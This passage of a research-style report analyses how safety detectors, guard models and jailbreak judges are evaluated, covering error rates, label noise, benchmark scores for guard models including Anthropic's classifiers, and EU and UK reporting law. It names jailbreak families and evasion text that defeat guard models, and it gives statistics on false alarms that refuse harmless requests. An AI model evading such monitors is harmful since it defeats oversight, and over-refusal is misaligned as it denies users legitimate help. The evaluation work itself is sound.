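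For SALLIE on Phi-3.5 text, 3 false alarms in 600 give an interval of 0.1% to 1.5%, so the true rate may be close to the cap. For Gemma-3 text, 36 in 600 give an interval of 4% to 8%, which is far too high to be explained by chance. In the running example, detector B raised one false alarm on the benchmark's 1,000 harmless items. Its interval is 0.003% to 0.56%, or about 25 to 5,600 false alarms per million items of live traffic.

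Resampling by group matters because near-copies of a prompt add little information. Kumar and Sahaym ran each test with five random seeds, but the retrieved documents hardly changed between runs, so they resampled the 40 questions and kept each question's five runs together. If an evaluator treats 500 rewordings of one jailbreak as 500 independent attacks, the confidence interval will be much too narrow.

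McNemar's test uses only the items on which two detectors disagree, which removes differences due to the difficulty of the test set. A bootstrap can also account for the choice of threshold, but only if the evaluator chooses the threshold again in every resample. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge this problem in their comparisons with competitors, where they reset Gate's threshold on the same prompts they then used to score it. No interval accounts for a change in traffic, which probably caused SALLIE's high rate on text.

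### When the labels are wrong

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a few wrong labels can outnumber the real errors. Suppose 0.5% of the items labeled harmless are in fact harmful, and the detector flags all of them. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is

0.5% × 1 + 99.5% × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%.

Five of every six apparent false alarms are then correct flags. The same labels raise detector A's measured false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.5% and detector B's from 0.1% to 0.5%. A therefore seems to produce 5 times as many false alarms as B, when it actually produces 20 times as many.

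Wrong labels do more damage when the developer uses them to set a threshold. If the false positive rate is capped at 0.1%, the detector may flag only one in every 1,000 items labeled harmless. But if five of those 1,000 are actually harmful, the threshold has to be high enough to miss at least four of them. If the mislabeled items resemble other harmful items, recall will be 20% at most, even for a detector that could otherwise have caught every harmful item.

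Checking every label in a large harmless set takes too long, but reviewers can get most of the benefit by rereading just the flagged items. In a set of 10,000, a measured false-positive rate of 0.6% means 60 items to read. To compare detectors fairly, reviewers should reread every item that any detector flagged, without knowing which one flagged it. When setting a threshold, they should read the highest-scoring items first.

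Removing every doubtful item would create the opposite error, because reviewers are most likely to doubt harmless questions about poisons or malware, which are also the ones that cause false alarms. Bista and colleagues warn of a similar bias in calibration sets of emails that a system or an analyst had already cleared, which are not a random sample of legitimate mail.

### Automatic judges of jailbreaks

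Researchers often use an automatic judge to decide whether a jailbreak worked. The judge is itself a detector, and it makes both kinds of error. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two data sets:

- JailbreakQR has 400 pairs of questions and answers from four models, including refusals. Three people labeled each pair.
- JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with refusals left out. People labeled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks.

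Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so that differences would reflect their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own trained classifier.

| Judge | Accuracy, JailbreakQR | F1, JailbreakQR | Accuracy, JailMeter-Eva | F1, JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| StrongReject | 89.5% | 89.8% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

JADES splits the harmful question into parts and scores the answer on each. It had the lowest false-positive rates, 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongReject first checks whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. The JailbreakBench judge gives a single overall verdict and had the lowest F1 on JailbreakQR, 81.2%. On JailMeter-Eva its accuracy was 85.5%, but its precision was 64.7%.

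These figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge detected 55 of the 73 real successes on JailMeter-Eva and counted 30 failures as successes. It would therefore report 85 successes, an attack success rate of 25.8% instead of 22.1%. The gap between these rates understates the judge's errors, because the 18 successes it missed cancel out more than half of the 30 false ones.

The inflation is much greater when few attacks succeed. If a is the true success rate, the judge reports

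aR + (1 − a)F,

where R is its recall and F is its false-positive rate. Suppose a new safeguard reduces the true success rate to 1%. With its error rates from JailMeter-Eva, the JailbreakBench judge would report 12.3%, and JADES would report 4.8%. Real figures would probably be lower, because a good safeguard produces mostly refusals, which are easier to judge. But a researcher could still conclude that a safeguard leaves many attacks working when nearly all of them fail.

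A researcher who knows R and F can estimate the true rate as (reported rate − F) / (R − F). This works poorly when the reported rate is close to F, because a small error in F then greatly changes the estimate. It is more reliable to have people check the reported successes, which will be few if the safeguard works.

A judge's false positives can also make a detector look worse than it is. If the judge labels a useless answer harmful and the detector correctly passes it, the evaluator counts a miss. On JailMeter-Eva, 30 of the 85 answers that the JailbreakBench judge labeled successful were actually unsuccessful. A perfect detector of harmful answers would flag only the other 55, so its measured recall would be 65%.

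The judges make errors, but their ranking is less certain. On JailMeter-Eva, JADES made 16 errors and StrongReject made 23, which is a small difference across 330 answers. The developers of JADES also created JailbreakQR, although JADES did best on JailMeter-Eva as well. Both data sets are in English. The people who labeled JailbreakQR sometimes disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

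## What developers, benchmarks and regulators report

A company can use a published evaluation to choose a detector if it can calculate total cost on its own traffic from the results. Besides its own cost ratio and live prevalence, it needs the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. If the evaluation doesn't report the false-alarm rate, the company can calculate it from recall, precision and the prevalence of the test set. The evaluation should also describe the threshold, because the rates apply only at that threshold. Many recent evaluations include these numbers but lead with a score that doesn't show them.

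### Error rates behind an accuracy ranking

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. It ranks the models by accuracy but also reports the share of harmful and of harmless prompts that each classified correctly. The last column of the table applies those rates to the running example, where one item in 1,000 of live traffic is harmful and a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

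| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Total cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 8.8% | 123,900 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 8.2% | 125,900 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 12.0% | 165,700 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% | 443,400 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% | 183,400 |

Flagging nothing would have a total cost of 200,000. LlamaGuard-3-1B is 11.5 points more accurate than LlamaGuard-3-8B, but its total cost is more than twice as high, and a company would do better with no detector than with it. Even Qwen3Guard is worth running on this traffic only if a miss is more than about 107 times as bad as a false alarm. Most of the harmless prompts came from ordinary conversations, so deliberately difficult cases don't explain the high false-alarm rates.

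The error rates are less certain for models that sometimes gave no clear verdict. In Young's error analysis, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through 12.5% of the harmful prompts, but the main results imply 50.1%. The main results probably count unreadable outputs as errors, while the error analysis counts them as neither passed nor blocked. In 11.1% of its responses, this model answered the request instead of classifying it.

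A company that deploys such a model has to decide whether to block or allow a prompt when the verdict is unreadable. If the system blocks the prompt, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has a recall of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 34.3%. If the system allows it, recall falls to 49.9% and the false-alarm rate to 25.7%. This choice moves the operating point, as changing the threshold does.

Young's main finding is that guard models do much worse on new attacks. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public data sets to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, and LlamaGuard-3-8B's fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set and only 7% of the new one, and that difference alone lowers the accuracy of any model that labels most prompts harmless.

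The published rates make it possible to separate a fall in recall from the effect of removing harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% on the public attacks to between 29% and 36% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the change in mix. Young recommends judging guard models by this drop in accuracy, which would favor models that raise many false alarms, since they have less accuracy to lose when the harmless prompts are removed.

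Some of the new prompts are also hard to label. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. Two annotators could agree that this is social engineering, but a general-purpose chatbot could still answer it safely because it has no such database.

### A weighted F1 that is close to accuracy

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, report a weighted F1 of 95.8% for a system in which language-model agents compare prompts and answers with a growing library of known jailbreaks. This weighted F1 is the average of the F1 for jailbreaks and the F1 for harmless prompts, weighted by each class's share of the test set.

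The test used 1,440 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts. Combining these counts with the reported recall and false-alarm rates reproduces the published scores for GuardrailAgent and Llama Guard 4, the strongest system it was compared with.

| | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1 | 0.958 | 0.835 |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Recall | 93.9% | 72.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.6% | 0.1% |
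| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 5.5% | 41.9% |
| Total cost on live traffic, c = 50 | 19,000 | 15,000 |
| Total cost on live traffic, c = 200 | 28,200 | 57,000 |

The weighted F1 is almost identical to accuracy here, and it also weights a miss about the same as a false alarm on the test set. It does not show the sixteenfold difference in the two systems' false-alarm rates. The systems differ much as detectors A and B do, and which one's errors do less total harm on live traffic depends on whether a miss is more or less than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm.

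That break-even ratio is uncertain. Llama Guard 4 raised one false alarm in 1,000 prompts, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.56%, which would lower the ratio to about 47. Chang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 at its default settings, and a lower threshold might have caught more attacks at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Chang and colleagues play down GuardrailAgent's 16 false alarms because most of the flagged prompts don't lead modern models to produce anything unsafe. But this only confirms that the prompts were harmless, and the system would still have refused the users' requests. The paper's two examples ask for a coding exercise for interns and a one-day itinerary for Rome, and both begin by assigning the chatbot a role. The test set has only 100 role-play prompts. If all 16 false alarms were among them, the false-alarm rate would be 16% on role play and zero on everything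 else.

Recall also varies by attack family. GuardrailAgent caught every prompt made with two fixed templates, AIM and DevMode, but only 70% to 77% of those made with PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. GuardrailAgent's library includes prompts from the same collection as the two templates, so its perfect scores partly measure how well it recognizes text it already has.

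The usual expected-cost formula leaves out the cost of running the system. Chang and colleagues put this at about $0.009 for a query that passes through both stages, or about $9,000 per million such queries. If a false alarm costs $2, that is as much as 4,500 false alarms would cost.

### Averages over categories and data sets

In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on a benchmark of more than 100,000 items from eight fields, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They used language models to write items that break a rule in a published policy, then to rewrite those items as harmless ones on the same topic. The benchmark therefore has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and the harmless ones are difficult to classify.

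Kang and colleagues chose recall, the false-alarm rate and F1 as their metrics. They left out ranking scores because many commercial services return only a verdict. Their main results table gives F1 and recall. On a single balanced test set, these two numbers are enough to work out the false-alarm rate:

F = 2R/F1 − R − 1.

But some published numbers don't fit this formula. ShieldGemma 2B's recall of 40.0% and F1 of 0.268 on cybersecurity would imply a false-alarm rate of 159%, which is impossible. The scores are probably averages over risk categories or item types, and an averaged F1 can't be converted back into error rates.

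The averages also hide poor performance. Flagging everything on a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.667, and only six of the 19 models scored higher than that on messaging platforms. The score for a single category can also fall while the average rises. Average F1 on risks drawn from Instagram's policies rose from 0.294 for the first version of LlamaGuard to 0.605 for the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions.

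Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in June 2026. The benchmark averages F1 over three public data sets. The company worked with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

| Data set | Prompts tested | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
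| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 unsafe prompts, and 250 safe ones with words that often appear in unsafe requests |

Each data set counts for a third of the score, so that ToxicChat doesn't dominate. One prompt in XSTest therefore has about as much influence as 11 in ToxicChat. The data sets also imply different cost ratios, because F1 depends on prevalence. If detectors A and B each had the same error rates on every data set, B would have the higher F1 on ToxicChat (0.882 against 0.857) and A would have the higher F1 on XSTest (0.962 against 0.888). A would have the higher average across the two, although ToxicChat is closer to live traffic.

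Artificial Analysis also charts recall and specificity (the share of safe content allowed, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate) for each data set, so readers can calculate costs themselves instead of relying on the average. The article advises them to "lean toward whichever error is cheaper", which is a qualitative version of the expected-cost rule.

The results depend partly on instructions that Artificial Analysis wrote. Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, apply whatever policy the user supplies, and Artificial Analysis gave each of them one broad policy for all three data sets. The data sets define harm differently, so some apparent errors may reflect differences between that policy and the labels. A company with its own policy would get different error rates from the same models.

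### The lean towards misses

Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models have a "conservative bias", meaning that the models tend to flag too little. On social media content, the models averaged 70.1% precision and 47.9% recall. On a balanced set, these averages correspond to a miss rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, or roughly 2.5 misses for every false alarm.

If one item in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 390 false alarms for every miss. The harmless items in real traffic would be easier to classify than those in the benchmark, so the false-alarm rate would probably be much lower. Even so, the finding describes the mix of errors on a balanced test and doesn't show that the models' thresholds are too high for live use.

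Not every detector favors precision over recall. WildGuard had a recall of 85.1% on messaging platforms and an F1 of 0.760, which implies that its precision was lower than its recall. In the benchmark that ranked models by recall, Qwen Guard flagged two-thirds of all items. Such results depend on each developer's default threshold and on how the evaluators treated doubtful verdicts.

Attacks can make a detector miss more harmful content without changing its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five of the better models had all flagged and added text designed to evade detection. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 92.8% of them on average, while WildGuard missed 19.8%. The two models had similar F1 scores on unmodified finance items (0.850 and 0.865), so those scores were of little use in predicting this difference.

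### Refusals and attacks in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's figures for its weapons detectors are closer to live use because they include real traffic. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) relays the company's result for the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. If the same attacks were tested with and without the classifiers, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That version also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and nearly all of the added refusals were presumably false alarms.

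With those two rates, the first version would produce about 51 misses and 3,800 false alarms on the example's live traffic. At c = 200, its total cost would be about 14,000, less than half of detector A's. But the recall was measured on test attacks and the false-alarm rate on ordinary users, and people who attack the live system may use other methods. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the refusals and a 23% increase in computing costs made the system less practical to deploy.

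Their successor system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, which is an upper limit on its false-alarm rate. The evidence on misses is the rate at which paid testers found serious vulnerabilities, which fell from 1.9 per 100,000 attempts with the older filters to 0.9 with the new exchange classifier. These rates are based on only 13 and 2 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally secure, a gap at least this large in the new classifier's favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

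Vulnerabilities found per attempt can't replace recall in a cost calculation. One vulnerability may be a method that works for many requests, and many attempts may fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. Attempts are also far from independent when a tester learns from each refusal.

Developers who publish flag rates need to specify what happens after a flag. In the newer design described in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage flags over 100 times as much traffic as the full system, but it passes those exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them.

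A detector's recall also applies only to the traffic it checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a gap in coverage, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and write conversations for training. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging.

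Anthropic later scanned these exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. The strength of that evidence depends on the scan's miss rate. For any detector, recall over all traffic is its measured recall multiplied by the share of harmful items it checks. If a tenth of harmful requests bypassed detector A, its recall over all traffic would fall from 95% to 85.5%, but its benchmark result would not change.

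### Labels from a stronger classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to process the instruction and write a few words.

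Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system covers a large part of Claude's traffic and that it flags conversations for later review rather than blocking them.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. Reporting recall together with the false-alarm rate is good practice, as is reporting it separately for serious cases. If a quarter of the stronger classifier's flags were high priority, recall on the rest would be about 73%.

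However, the reference labels came from a classifier rather than from people, so the 78% measures how often one detector agrees with another. Suppose the stronger classifier performed like detector B on the example's live traffic, flagging 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. Self-assessment would then flag 78% of these 1,799 conversations, or about 1,403.

In the worst case, those 1,403 would consist of all 999 harmless conversations and only 404 of the harmful ones, for a true recall of 40%. In the best case, they would include all 800 harmful ones, and self-assessment would also flag the 200 that the stronger classifier had missed, for a true recall of 100%. The stronger classifier may be much better than B, which would narrow the range, but readers would need its error rates to know by how much.

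Some of the apparent false alarms could also be correct. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the reference classifier was one of those methods, these discoveries would count as false alarms in the evaluation. Human reviewers could settle this by labeling a random sample from each of the four combinations of the two classifiers' results, including conversations that neither flagged.

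For a review team, the 1% false-positive rate matters more than the difference between 78% and 94%. If the reference labels were correct and one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, self-assessment would flag about 10,770 conversations per million, and 7% of those would be harmful. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 900 hours. The priority score is useful because it lets reviewers start with the most serious cases.

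### Refusals and answers in one index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index. It scores chatbot models, with any filters their providers apply, on five evaluations of harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score highest if only refusals counted.

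If the mean is arithmetic and refusals have weight w, then

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate.

One point of refusal is worth w/(1 − w) points of compliance. Converting this to a cost ratio requires the number of harmless requests per harmful one:

c = [w/(1 − w)] × [(1 − π)/π].

| Weight on refusals, w | Implied c with equal numbers | Implied c at 0.1% prevalence | Score for refusing everything |
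|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 999 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1,998 | 67% |
| 3/4 | 3 | 2,997 | 75% |

Equal weights give balanced accuracy. Putting more weight on refusals implies a cost ratio above 999 on the example's live traffic, and detector A would beat detector B at every such weight. An arithmetic mean would also reward indiscriminate refusal. With w = 2/3, a model that refused everything would tie with one that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean would give the model that refused everything a score of zero, but the implied cost ratio would then change with the model's score, as it does for F1.

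A high ratio is easier to defend for this index than for a general benchmark. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out matters of judgment such as bias. The harmless requests concern the same kinds of harm, so models will probably refuse them more often than they refuse harmless requests in everyday use.

The index tests proprietary models through their providers' own services and open models without separate safety classifiers. This matches what an attacker could do, since anyone can run an open model without its filters. For a company that plans to run an open model behind a detector, though, the score covers only the model, not the detector.

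### What readers can calculate

| Evaluation | Recall | False-alarm rate | Prevalence | Main obstacle to calculating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Yes | Yes | 65% | Unreadable verdicts |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 59% | Only 16 false alarms, on simple prompts |
| Kang and colleagues, main results | Yes | No | 50% | Averaged F1 scores |
| Artificial Analysis, guard models | Yes | Yes | 7% (ToxicChat), 44% (XSTest) | Different definitions of harm |
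| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | About 95% | About 0.38% | Unknown | Rates from different material |
| Cunningham and colleagues, live system | Testers' discoveries instead | At most about 0.05% | Unknown | No recall on a sample of attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 78% of reference flags | 1% | Unknown | Labels from another classifier |

When an evaluation gives both error rates, readers can supply their own estimate of an unknown prevalence, but the effect of changing the threshold is harder to work out. The academic tests and the guard-model benchmark by Artificial Analysis mostly use each model's verdict without adjusting the threshold, so readers can calculate costs at one operating point but can't tell whether a different threshold would suit them better.

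### Legal duties to publish error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online intermediaries, except small companies, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, they must describe any automated moderation and publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large online platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. This breakdown could reveal uneven errors like those Chu and colleagues found in Taiwan.

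Article 15 does not define the rate of error. On the example's live traffic, detector A misclassifies 2.0% of all items, misses 5% of harmful items, and is wrong on 95.5% of the items it flags. A company could call any of these its error rate. The 2.0% figure alone would not distinguish A from a detector that misses every harmful item and flags 1.9% of the harmless ones.

The Act covers search engines and services that carry or store content from users, and it defines content moderation in terms of that content. A stand-alone chatbot fits this definition poorly because its answers come from the company's own model. A chatbot built into a social network or search engine is more likely to fall under the Act.

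In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Accredited products must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on auditing how each product works and possibly also testing its performance independently. In its codes of practice, Ofcom asks certain services that match images against known abuse material to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, but it sets no numerical target.

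As passed in 2023, the UK law covers search services, pornography sites, and services where users encounter one another's content. It therefore applies to a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share what they make, but not to one that only talks privately with each user. Neither law clearly requires the developer of such a private chatbot to publish a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.
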